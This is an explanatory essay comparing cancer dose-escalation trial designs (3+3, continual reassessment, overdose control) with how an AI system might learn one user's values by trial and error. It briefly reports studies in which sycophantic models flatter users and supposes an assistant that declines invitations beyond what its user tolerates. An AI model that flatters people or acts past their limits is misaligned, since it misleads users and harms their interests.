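# What dose-escalation trials teach about learning a user's values without harming them

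## Phase I trials and personalised value learning: the shared problem

A phase I trial is an early study of a drug in people, often the first, and is mainly meant to find a dose that later trials can use. Animal studies suggest a starting dose, but only human trials can show how much people tolerate, so investigators learn which doses are harmful partly by giving them. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that adapts to one user faces a similar problem. It can learn how bluntly to criticise someone's work, or how much to do without asking, by trying a behaviour and watching the reaction, but some of what it tries will be wrong for that person. Statisticians have worked on rules for choosing trial doses for more than half a century. It is not yet known whether those rules would help AI systems learn a user's values, and the analogy needs to be tested separately for each safeguard.

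### Finding a dose by giving it

Most phase I trials enrol healthy volunteers. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so cancer trials usually enrol patients who have not responded to standard treatment (Saxena, Rubens and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*). Such patients are rare, and the trials are small, typically with tens of people.

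Later-stage trials assign patients at random to the treatments being compared. A phase I trial that did this across every dose would expose some patients to very high toxicity, give others a dose too weak to treat their cancer, and spread its few patients too thinly. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, give these reasons for choosing each dose based on the results so far. Trials can still randomise patients once escalation has ruled out the dangerous doses. According to Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, the US regulator now recommends randomisation, where appropriate, to compare a few candidate doses.

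Dose escalation needs a definition of harm that nobody can adjust afterwards, so investigators list in advance the side effects that count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), meaning one severe enough to count against raising the dose. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) describes how they usually take the list from a standard scale, which runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death), and count side effects of grade 3 or higher.

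The target toxicity rate is the share of patients with a DLT that the trial accepts at its chosen dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts the usual range at 20 to 33 percent. That sounds high, and the reason for it is specific to drugs that kill cells. Doctors assume that such a drug does more against the tumour as it does more damage elsewhere, so a dose with no toxicity is probably a useless one. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is then the dose *d* for which

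Pr(DLT | dose = *d*) = target toxicity rate.

If a trial's target toxicity rate is 25 percent, on average one patient in four will have a severe side effect at the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Any dose above the MTD is an overdose, even if the patient is unharmed.

### The 3+3 rule and its arithmetic

Most cancer trials look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) with a rule simple enough to run without a statistician. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) traces the rule to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. Li and colleagues found it in about 74 percent of the trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022.

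1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose.
2. If none has a DLT, treat three new patients at the next dose up.
3. If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. Go up if none of these three has a DLT; otherwise stop.
4. If two or three of the first three have a DLT, stop.
5. After stopping, take the dose just below as the MTD.

Let *p* be the true probability of a DLT at the current dose. The trial moves up in two ways. All three patients may escape, with probability (1−*p*)³. Or exactly one of three has a DLT, with probability 3*p*(1−*p*)², and the next three all escape, with probability (1−*p*)³. Together:

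Pr(move up) = (1−*p*)³ + 3*p*(1−*p*)²(1−*p*)³.

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) gives the same expression. At *p* = 0.1, the trial moves past the dose 91 percent of the time. This falls to 71 percent at *p* = 0.2 and 49 percent at *p* = 0.3. Even at *p* = 0.5, where the drug severely harms half the patients, it is still 17 percent.

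These chances multiply over a whole trial. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (O'Quigley and Zohar, 2006) gives an example with six doses whose true DLT probabilities are 3, 22, 45, 60, 80 and 95 percent. The target is 20 percent, so the second dose is the MTD. With these probabilities, the formula gives the 3+3 rule a 50 percent chance of choosing the second dose. The rule chooses the first dose 33 percent of the time and the third or higher 15 percent of the time, and in about one trial in a hundred it stops at the first dose without choosing any. In 66 percent of trials, at least three people receive the third dose, with its 45 percent risk. The rule can choose the correct dose, the second, only after two people have had a DLT on the third.

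Each step rests on little evidence. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one patient in three has a DLT, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8 to 90.6 percent. With two in six, it still runs from 4.3 to 77.7 percent. The rule also ignores what happened at every other dose, which is why O'Quigley and Zohar call it memoryless. Model-based designs, such as the continual reassessment method, pool results from all doses. Although the 3+3 rule tends in practice towards a DLT rate of about 20 percent, investigators who use it never state a target. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* singles out this weakness, which means the final dose can carry a risk far from the one doctors would have accepted.

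### Values, preferences and feedback

Personalisation means adapting a system's behaviour to one user from information about that user. Value learning is a more ambitious version in which the system estimates what the user cares about, including on reflection. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a digital assistant that handles a lecturer's email. When a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, the assistant politely refuses because the lecturer has refused such requests before. The lecturer would have said yes. The assistant followed the precedents but missed that the lecturer's care for students outweighed the rule in a case this serious.

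Hegemann and colleagues define values as aims or ways of acting that a person considers desirable across situations and ranks by importance. A preference is a ranking of particular options in a particular situation. Feedback is the signal a system can record, such as a rating, a click or a choice between two answers. Researchers often conflate these. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in.

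The substitution matters because people form preferences from their values, their circumstances and what they know, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). On that view, a preference is evidence, sometimes poor, about a value. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control.

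Feedback can favour the more harmful response. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of truth or their interests, yet participants in two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most people who could choose a response style picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks of use, people reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. A system that measured harm by ratings would have missed these effects. The nearest medical equivalent is a drug that makes patients feel well while it injures them. A trial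 would detect the injury only if its DLTs included something other than how patients felt.

### Asking, observing and trying

A system can learn a user's values by asking questions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a method that scores a person on 19 basic values using a psychological questionnaire, then works out which of those values a given request touches. *VISTA* (2026) describes a method that infers a user's values from a few survey answers, picks each next question according to what is still uncertain, and decides when to stop. Asking exposes the user to very little risk, but a mistaken profile still does damage later. On one forced-choice test, steering a model towards users' inferred values made it 3.7 percentage points less accurate at predicting the answers of users who held the majority view, even though the method helped overall.

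Observation places no extra burden on the user, since the behaviour happens anyway. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that even switching a robot off gives information about what a person wants. But observing people and asking them can give different results. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts by predicted engagement. They found that users did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them.

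The remaining source is the one that resembles a drug trial, in which the system tries a behaviour and watches the reaction. Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options of unknown worth, named after slot machines. Suppose a tutoring program can explain with worked examples or with guiding questions. Worked examples have helped a student six times in ten, and guiding questions once in two. If the program always uses worked examples, it will never find out whether guiding questions would have helped eight times in ten. Exploration means choosing guiding questions now, even though worked examples look better, partly to learn from the result. The resulting loss is called regret, the total gap between what the student got and what the best option would have given.

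Aziz and colleagues cite a classic result that any method that performs well on every bandit problem must keep trying each inferior option, and in a drug trial these options include overdoses. The number of times it tries each one grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built such a learner for a tutoring chatbot. For each question it shows answers in two of six teaching styles and records which one the student picks. If *U* is the worth of an answer to that student, the regret for one question is

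*r* = 2*U*(best) − *U*(first shown) − *U*(second shown),

so the student pays for both answers on the screen. Compared with showing random pairs, the learner removed 44 to 48 percent of the avoidable regret on students and topics it had never met. The students were language models playing a part, so no person bore any of that regret, and how real students would react remains unknown.

*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu et al., 2026) makes the trade-off between loss and information explicit. Each comparison sets the style that currently looks best against the challenger with the smallest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information. The system can therefore choose a bad option if it would learn enough from it. The ratio doesn't rule out any option for being too risky, whereas overdose control in some drug trials caps the probability of an overdose. Regret also has no counterpart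 to a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), so by this measure an answer that humiliates a student differs only in degree from one that bores the student.

Dose-finding fits the bandit framework with one change to the definition of the best option, which is usually the one with the highest average reward. Aziz and colleagues define the best dose as the one whose probability of causing a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is closest to the target, so the learner is looking for the limit of acceptable toxicity.

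### Setting the two problems side by side

| Phase I trial | Personalised value learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose level | One setting of a behaviour, such as how often an assistant acts without asking | Doses have an order; many behaviours do not |
| DLT | A reaction or consequence that designers have listed in advance as serious harm | Medicine has a common grading scale, while designers must write their own list |
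| Target toxicity rate | The share of occasions with such a harm that the user would accept | Toxicity hints that a cancer drug is working; upsetting a user seldom hints at anything good |
| Patient | One occasion on which the system tries a setting | A new patient bears each risk in the trial; the same user bears all of them here |
| Cohort | A run of occasions at one setting before any change | One bad occasion may colour the next |
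| MTD | The furthest setting at which this user's rate of harm equals the accepted rate | The MTD describes a population; a user's limit belongs to one person and may move |

The most immediate problem is that Puech's six teaching styles have no order. Dose escalation relies on the usual assumption that a patient who has a DLT at one dose would also have one at any higher dose, so a result at one dose informs predictions about the others. A system cannot start with the lowest teaching style because there isn't one, and learning that a student tolerates one style does not establish whether they will tolerate another. Dose-escalation rules can therefore apply only to behaviours that vary by degree.

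The main structural difference is who receives the doses. Most cancer phase I trials assign each patient to one level and learn about a population. *Phase I dose escalation and pharmacokinetic study of pluronic polymer-bound doxorubicin (SP1049C)* reports a typical protocol, which fixed each patient's dose level at enrolment and did not allow later increases. Some trials allow increases. The plan in *Regional Chemotherapy in Locally Advanced Pancreatic Cancer* lets patients who complete the first cycle without a dose-limiting toxicity move up a level, but it uses toxicity data only from each patient's first level. Personalisation exposes one person repeatedly to learn about that person alone.

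Some trial statisticians would prefer to tailor the dose to each patient. O'Quigley and Zohar write that the most ethical design would treat each patient at their own maximum tolerated dose (MTD). *Dose Titration Algorithm Tuning (DTAT) should supersede 'the' Maximum Tolerated Dose (MTD)* rejects the idea of a single MTD for ignoring differences in patients' bodies and in what they want from treatment.

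The 3+3 arithmetic means something different when the same user is exposed repeatedly. Suppose every user has a fixed limit, and a certain setting exceeds it for 30 percent of users. A trial that drew three new people at a time would move past that setting 49 percent of the time. When the rule is applied to repeated occasions with one user, that user's limit determines the result. Seventy percent of users are never harmed at that setting, and the system correctly moves them up. The other 30 percent are harmed on both the first and second occasions, because the rule needs two DLTs before it stops, and the second harm gives the system no new information. If reactions instead vary from day to day, and a user has an independent 30 percent chance of harm on each occasion, the formula applies as it does in a trial. The system then moves past the setting 49 percent of the time, on very weak evidence.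 At the start, it cannot distinguish between these two kinds of user.

The division between populations and individuals is also less sharp in practice than the table suggests. Puech and colleagues' learner uses earlier students' choices to decide where to start with each new student, so its first users, like the first patients in a trial, take risks that benefit later ones.

A user can also change while being studied. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system may satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they want. A person who seems to tolerate a behaviour better after a month may have had a higher limit all along, or may have grown used to something they would have refused earlier. A trial that gives each patient only one dose level does not have to distinguish between these explanations.

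## The continual reassessment method and a trial it steered badly

In 1990 O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which, unlike the memoryless 3+3 rule, uses every result at every dose to choose the next one. This requires a curve that links dose to risk. A trial of twenty patients is too small to determine the whole curve, so doctors guess most of its shape in advance and the data adjust it. In simulations the CRM finds the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) more often than the 3+3 rule does. But in a trial published in 2008, it recommended a higher dose just after both patients at the current dose had suffered a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

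### One update, with numbers

Investigators begin by guessing the probability of a DLT at each dose. Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013), in *bcrm*, use a fictitious trial with seven doses and a target toxicity rate of 30 percent. A model with a single unknown number, α, turns the guesses into a curve:

risk at a dose = (guessed risk at that dose)^α.

If α is 1, the guesses are right. A higher α means every dose is safer than the doctors guessed, and a lower α means every dose is more dangerous. The guesses stay fixed and the trial estimates only α, so one patient's result at one dose changes the estimated risk at all seven.

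Before anyone takes the drug, α has a prior distribution with density e^(−α) and mean 1. Suppose the first patient takes 5 mg, where the guessed risk is 5 percent, and has no DLT. The probability of that result is 1 − 0.05^α. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, and the new mean of α is

∫ α e^(−α) (1 − 0.05^α) dα ÷ ∫ e^(−α) (1 − 0.05^α) dα = 0.937 ÷ 0.750 = 1.25,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Raising each guess to the power 1.25 gives the new estimates. If the patient had had a DLT, the mean would have fallen to 0.25.

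| Dose | Guessed risk | Estimate after no DLT at 5 mg | Estimate after a DLT at 5 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 5% | 2% | 47% |
| 10 mg | 10% | 6% | 56% |
| 15 mg | 20% | 13% | 67% |
| 25 mg | 30% | 22% | 74% |
| 40 mg | 35% | 27% | 77% |
| 50 mg | 40% | 32% | 80% |
| 60 mg | 45% | 37% | 82% |

The CRM gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. That dose was 25 mg at the outset. After one harmless result at 5 mg, it is 50 mg, ten times the highest dose anyone has taken. Two more harmless results at 5 mg would make it 60 mg, the highest dose available. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies entirely on the doctors' guess about the shape of the dose-risk curve to infer the risk at 50 mg from a patient on 5 mg. By default, Sweeting and colleagues' software therefore does not skip doses when raising the dose, so the second patient would get 10 mg.

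### Sixteen harmless results and two harmful ones

The trial that Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer described in 2008 had fifteen dose levels, numbered from 1 to 250 on the dose scale, and a target of 30 percent. Sweeting and Wheeler (2019), in *Bayesian Continual Reassessment Method for Phase I Dose-Escalation Trials*, reproduce its data up to the disputed decision:

| Level | Dose | Guessed risk | Patients | DLTs |
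|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5% | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 25 | 5% | 2 | 2 |

*Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes the trial. The investigators expected the MTD to be level 10, a dose of 50, but started at level 1 and went up one level at a time. After sixteen patients without a DLT, the model put the MTD at level 12, and the researchers agreed to skip from level 4 to level 7. Both patients treated at level 7 had a DLT. The CRM then recommended level 9, a dose of 40.

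The same model, fitted to the data in the table, gives an estimated risk of about 17 percent at a dose of 25, 24 percent at 30 and 33 percent at 40, so 40 is indeed closest to the target. The estimate at dose 25 is only 17 percent, even though both patients given that dose had DLTs, because the sixteen patients before them had none. Raising that estimate to the target of 30 percent would require an α of 0.40. The risks at the four lowest doses would then be 16 to 23 percent, and the chance of sixteen patients in a row having no DLT would be only 3 percent.

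A doctor would probably think of a simpler explanation, that the drug is harmless at 10 and dangerous at 25, but the model could not represent it. With guesses of 2.5 and 5 percent at those doses, the estimated risks never differ by more than 8 percentage points, whatever the value of α. The calculation therefore treated both doses as fairly safe and the last two patients as unlucky.

The model did respond to the toxicities by lowering its estimate of the MTD from level 12 to level 9, but the trial was still at level 7. Oron and Hoff cite a proof by the statistician Ying Kuen Cheung that a one-parameter CRM cannot recommend an increase after a DLT if the current dose is already its estimated MTD. Cheung calls a design coherent if it never raises the dose right after a DLT or lowers it right after a harmless result. The CRM can give incoherent advice while a trial is still climbing towards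 a higher estimated MTD, as this one was because it had started low as a precaution.

The investigators paused the trial and redesigned it. They adopted a curve with two parameters, for height and steepness, and a decision rule that penalised toxicity more heavily. These changes had different effects. A worked example in *NBG*, part of the documentation for the dose-finding package escalation, fits a two-parameter curve to nearly the same data (with one fewer patient who had no toxicity). With the curve alone, the next patients stay at level 7, and the trial moves down to level 6 only when the decision rule also guards against overdoses.

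In the real trial, nine more patients took level 6, a dose of 20, and two of them had a DLT. Level 6 became the recommended MTD. With those results included, the original model would still have selected level 8.

Nobody took the dose of 40, so we don't know whether it would have been an overdose. If the true risk at 25 had been exactly 30 percent, two DLTs in two patients would have happened 9 percent of the time. Two DLTs in nine patients at level 6 is compatible with a true rate from 3 to 60 percent. The stronger objection to the advice is that it depended on a guess about the shape of the curve between 10 and 25, and the last two patients had just given doctors good reason to doubt that guess.

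### What the added restrictions would have done

Such jumps had already harmed patients in other trials. Oron and Hoff describe a prostate cancer trial, published in 2004, that used the CRM with six dose levels and a target of 30 percent. It began at level 3, where none of six patients had a DLT, and went straight to level 6, where three of four did. The investigators went back down to level 4, where five of six had a DLT, and then to level 3, where three of six did. Half of the 22 patients had been severely harmed. By the end the model indicated level 2, which no patient had received.

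Statisticians now usually add fixed restrictions to the CRM. Saxena and colleagues list starting at the lowest dose and not escalating after a DLT among the changes that followed worries about toxic doses. Another is forbidding skipped doses. In *Combination Lenalidomide and Azacitidine* (2019), a leukaemia trial, the investigators were more cautious than the model required. Their best guess at the MTD was dose 1, but they started at dose 0 and allowed no skipping because they had read reports of severe complications at low doses after a transplant.

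Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues (2008) ran simulations with and without the no-skipping rule in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3* and found that the rule did not affect the method's performance. In the prostate trial, the rule would have kept the four patients at level 6 from receiving that dose, but the next cohort would then have gone to level 4, which turned out to be nearly as bad.

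The restrictions would have protected patients in the 2008 trial to different degrees. Without the agreed skip, the patients after level 4 would have taken 15 instead of 25. But after the two DLTs at 25, a ban on skipping would still have allowed an increase to 30. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* describes a more cautious decision rule, which picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target without exceeding it. That rule would also have allowed 30, because the model put the risk there at only 24 percent. A ban on raising the dose straight after a DLT would have prevented the increase, but the next patients could still have received 25.

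### Settling early, and sometimes on the wrong dose

The CRM also has a less obvious weakness that these restrictions do not fix. Oron and Hoff simulated trials with six dose levels, a target of 30 percent and sixteen cohorts of two patients. They compared the CRM with an up-and-down design, which raises the dose by one level if neither patient has a DLT and otherwise lowers it by one level.

In the scenario that suited the CRM best, it gave the MTD to an average of about 8.5 of the fifteen cohorts after the first, but in 14 percent of runs it gave the MTD to two cohorts or fewer. In another scenario the trial started at the correct dose, and in a fifth of runs the CRM moved off that dose immediately and never returned to it. To find out why, Oron and Hoff reran the trial with the same 32 simulated patients, changing only the order in which they entered. The results varied almost as widely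 as before, so most of the variation came from which patients arrived first.

Oron and Hoff counted a trial as settled once it had assigned the same dose five times in a row. About half of the CRM runs settled by the eighth cohort and 80 to 90 percent by the twelfth. Those that settled early were no more likely to have found the right dose. Oron and Hoff blame the practice of always giving the dose that currently looks best, more than the use of old data itself. After a handful of patients, each new result moves the estimates too little to change which dose is given next, even though the estimates are still very imprecise.

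A second set of simulations used 25 patients, treated one at a time, and thousands of randomly generated risk curves. It included an interval design, which has no curve at all and stays at a dose while the observed DLT rate there is within 10 percentage points of the target. The up-and-down design in this set went up after two harmless results in a row at the same dose and down after every DLT. With seven dose levels, the results were as follows:

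| Share of simulated trials | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct MTD | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Gave the MTD to at least half the patients after the first | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| Gave the MTD to fewer patients than an equal split across doses would | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Caused more than nine DLTs after the first patient | 5% | 10% | 3% |

O'Quigley, one of the CRM's inventors, regards early settling as a strength because it means the method needs little more information. O'Quigley and Zohar argue that designs with memory reach the MTD with fewer patients and treat more of them at or near it. The second row of the table partly supports this, but the third shows the risk that comes with it. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Oron and Hoff had published work on up-and-down designs. Their safety figures do not clearly favour either side. With four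 dose levels instead of seven, the CRM caused many DLTs in 4.8 percent of trials, compared with 5.8 percent for the up-and-down design.

One real trial shows how much the first patient can matter. A French team used the CRM in children, with a target treatment-failure rate of 10 percent. The treatment failed in the first child, and the model moved from the third level to the level where it expected the fewest failures. The next ten children received that level, and the treatment failed in none of them. Oron and Hoff report that the model would have needed fourteen successes in a row to leave that level. Part of the delay came from a guess that the failure rate there was 0.1 percent. With a guess of 1 percent, eight successes would have been enough.

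### Better than 3+3 on average

Despite these faults, the CRM is still usually better than the 3+3 rule at finding the MTD. Iasonos and colleagues simulated eight scenarios with a target of 25 percent. In seven of them, the CRM with 20 patients found the correct dose in 43 to 67 percent of trials, compared with 23 to 41 percent for 3+3. In the eighth, where two neighbouring doses had nearly the same risk, both methods found the correct dose in only about one trial in five. The CRM's advantage was small when the MTD was the second-lowest dose, because the CRM treated patients at higher doses before coming down. The 3+3 rule also caused fewer DLTs.

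In simulations, the CRM chose overly toxic doses more often than 3+3 did, and overly weak doses less often. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, an article on a kidney disease, reports 10,000 simulated trials of four doses with true toxicity risks of 0, 30, 40 and 60 percent. The CRM chose the dose with a 30 percent risk in 62 percent of trials, compared with 35 percent for 3+3. It chose one of the two more toxic doses in 27 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for 3+3. The 3+3 method chose the lowest dose, which was harmless, half the time. For a cancer patient, a dose too weak to work can be as serious an error as a toxic one.

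Adoption has been slow, and most phase I trials still use rule-based designs such as 3+3. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* attributes this to a shortage of expertise and usable software, and to clinicians' fear that they could not overrule the model, though the 2008 investigators did. Among newer designs, two-parameter models, including the Bayesian logistic regression model, now predominate in the recent literature, according to *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose-Finding Trials* (2025). However, these models can take longer to reach the MTD.

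### Limits on a model of one user

Suppose an assistant learns how much it may do without asking. Its designers order its settings from filing messages to sending routine replies to declining invitations, and describe the user's tolerance with a single number. Sixteen messages filed without complaint raise that number. If two declined invitations then upset the user, the model can wrongly attribute this to chance, as happened in 2008. The filed messages inform the estimate for invitations only through the designers' guess about how the settings are related. A second parameter would let the estimated risk rise more steeply, but it would not add evidence about invitations. Sweeting and colleagues warn that in such models the prior dominates inference about untested doses.

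Some limits should therefore hold whatever the model predicts. Starting at the mildest setting and moving up one step at a time restricts how far a wrong model can take the user at once. This works only if the steps are small. Going from filing messages to declining invitations might be one step on the designers' list but a very large one for the user.

The ban on increases after a serious harm also applies to assistants, but it needs to be stricter. An assistant that keeps its setting after a harm exposes the person it has just hurt to the same risk again, so it should step down after any harm on the designers' list, as an up-and-down design does. Coherence also forbids stepping down after a harmless result, but this rule deserves less weight for an assistant. In a trial it keeps patients from getting doses that are too weak, whereas an assistant that asks too often is usually only a nuisance.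 If a user asks for more caution, the assistant should comply however well the last action went.

Stepping down creates the same problem as in the French trial, where one early failure kept the allocation at one end of the range. Unlike a drug trial, an assistant can address this by asking the user whether to try the stronger setting again. That is safer than copying the up-and-down design in full, because that design avoids settling on one dose by moving back and forth around the MTD, which would regularly give the same user overdoses.

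The investigators in the 2008 trial also had time to intervene, and they stopped dosing to run simulations before treating anyone else. An assistant may decline a third invitation seconds after the second, before anyone has looked at what went wrong. It therefore needs a stopping rule that suspends the behaviour after repeated harm until a person has reviewed it, even if the updated model still rates the next action as safe.

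## The 5-fluorouracil trial: a cap on the probability of overdose

The continual reassessment method (CRM) sets each dose without regard to how uncertain its estimate of the risk is. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a more cautious rule, escalation with overdose control (EWOC). It approaches the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as fast as it can while keeping the probability of an overdose, given the results so far, within a fixed limit. In their simulations EWOC overdosed fewer patients than a version of the CRM, caused fewer dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) and estimated the MTD about as accurately. But the limit protects patients only if the model behind it is roughly right, and it does not restrict how far the dose can jump from one patient to the next.

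### From results to the next dose

Babb and colleagues described a trial of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil in patients with solid tumours, who also took fixed doses of two other drugs. The dose could be anything from 140 to 425 milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²), and the target toxicity rate was one third. Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials*, sets out the model, a logistic curve with two unknown numbers:

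Pr(DLT | dose = *x*) = e^(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*) ÷ (1 + e^(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*)), with *b*₁ above zero.

Few doctors have a view on *b*₀ or *b*₁, so the statisticians rewrote the curve in terms of the risk at the lowest dose and the MTD. Those two quantities determine the curve. For example, if the risk at 140 is 8 percent and the MTD is 300, the risk is 16 percent at 211 and 60 percent at 400.

At the outset the model treats every MTD between 140 and 425 as equally likely, and likewise every risk at the lowest dose between zero and one third. Each patient's result then changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Averaging over the risk at the lowest dose leaves the posterior distribution of the MTD, which shows how probable each possible MTD is given the data. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that the MTD lies below *x*, in other words that *x* is an overdose. The next patient takes the dose at which

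*H*(*x*) = alpha.

Alpha here is the feasibility bound, a different quantity from the α in the CRM's curve. The 5-fluorouracil trial kept the bound at 0.25, so according to the model each new dose had a one in four chance of being an overdose.

The first patient takes 140, and the trial stops if that dose causes a DLT. If it doesn't, the estimated risk at the lowest dose changes but the distribution of the MTD does not, because the prior treats the two as independent. The second patient therefore takes the dose a quarter of the way up the range, 140 + 0.25 × 285 = 211, although nothing observed in the trial supports that figure. If the true MTD were 165, the second patient would be overdosed.

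Wheeler simulated a trial of 40 patients with a true MTD of 300. The first ten had no DLT, and the dose climbed to 336. The eleventh had one, and the dose fell to 320. Nine of the 40 patients received more than 300, close to the one in four expected from alpha. Seventeen patients had DLTs, when about ten were expected, so by the end the dose had fallen to 214, where the true risk was only 16 percent.

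### Alpha as a price

The choice of alpha also sets a price on mistakes. EWOC's dose is the one with the smallest expected loss when

- an underdose costs alpha × (MTD − *x*), and
- an overdose costs (1 − alpha) × (*x* − MTD).

The loss from an overdose is therefore (1 − alpha)/alpha times the loss from an underdose of the same size. This ratio is 3 when alpha is 0.25, 9 when it is 0.1, and 1 when it is 0.5. The rule follows from this loss. Raising the dose by one unit adds 1 − alpha to the loss if the dose is already too high, which has probability *H*(*x*), and subtracts alpha if it is too low. The expected loss is lowest when these two effects balance, so that (1 − alpha)*H*(*x*) = alpha(1 − *H*(*x*)), which simplifies to *H*(*x*) = alpha.

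Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, stress that investigators choose alpha and the target toxicity rate separately. Doctors set the target low if the dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) could kill, while alpha is the probability they accept of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Tighiouart and Rogatko advocate the method but concede that its protection depends on the quality of the posterior distribution. If the prior is flat and the true MTD is close to the starting dose, the trial needs many patients before its estimate settles near the true MTD.

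### Raising alpha after a harm

Tighiouart and Rogatko proved that EWOC is coherent when alpha is fixed. A DLT makes low values of the MTD more probable, so *H*(*x*) rises or stays level at every dose and reaches 0.25 at a lower dose than before. A harmless result has the opposite effect.

A fixed alpha of 0.25 also keeps the trial below its own central estimate of the MTD, however many patients it has treated. Many investigators have therefore raised alpha towards 0.5 during the trial, reasoning that uncertainty shrinks as results come in, but it may not shrink much. In a trial of the drug R115777, with doses from 60 to 600 mg/m², Tighiouart and Rogatko raised alpha from 0.3 to 0.5. After 33 patients, the next dose was 328 mg/m², but the 95 percent interval for the MTD still ran from 161 to 536 mg/m².

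Wheeler proved that a rising alpha can make the design incoherent. A DLT lowers the next dose and a higher alpha raises it, so if alpha increases enough, the next dose rises despite the DLT. For each patient in the simulated 5-fluorouracil trial, Wheeler calculated how high alpha would have had to be to raise the next dose if that patient had had a DLT.

| Patient | Dose (mg/m²) | DLT in the simulated trial | Alpha that would raise the dose after a DLT |
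|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | No | 0.50 |
| 6 | 290 | No | 0.37 |
| 11 | 336 | Yes | 0.34 |
| 24 | 260 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 40 | 214 | No | 0.29 |

Patient 24 had a DLT at a dose of 260. With alpha still at 0.25, the next patient took 252. If the investigators had raised alpha to 0.30 then, the next dose would have been above 260. Real trials have used increases of 0.04 or 0.05. Early in a trial, it takes a much larger increase to raise the dose after a DLT, because each result still shifts the estimate a long way. When Wheeler gave the model a strong prior, worth about ten patients, an alpha of 0.30 was enough on average by the tenth patient.

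In *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) then simulated ten versions of the 5-fluorouracil trial to measure how often the dose rises after a DLT. In a design that raised alpha by 0.05 five times whatever the results, this happened at between 0.1 and 0.42 percent of the increases in alpha. Across the designs where it could happen, the dose rose by only 1 to 11 mg/m². With six fixed dose levels it almost never happened, but when it did the dose rose by 50 mg/m².

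The remedy is to raise alpha only after a patient without a DLT. In one version, alpha starts at 0.1 or 0.25 and rises by the same small step after each such patient, reaching 0.5 after about thirteen of them in a 40-patient trial. This guarantees coherence, and it is worth adopting even though the fault is rare, because in the simulations it found the MTD about as well as the designs that raise alpha regardless. Keeping alpha fixed is safer still, but with six dose levels it gave the fewest patients the MTD in eight of the ten scenarios.

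### The FDA's refusal in 2012

In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused an EWOC design for a trial of the cancer drug OVI-117, although it had approved other EWOC designs. The trial would have treated 30 patients at doses between 130 and 3,500 mg/m². *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) reports that the FDA wanted the protocol to state each dose level in advance. The FDA also wanted to limit each dose increase to 100 percent. Once any patient had a moderate (grade 2) side effect, it wanted at least three patients per level and increases of no more than 50 percent. If a third of the patients at a level had DLTs, the dose was not to rise even if the model recommended it.

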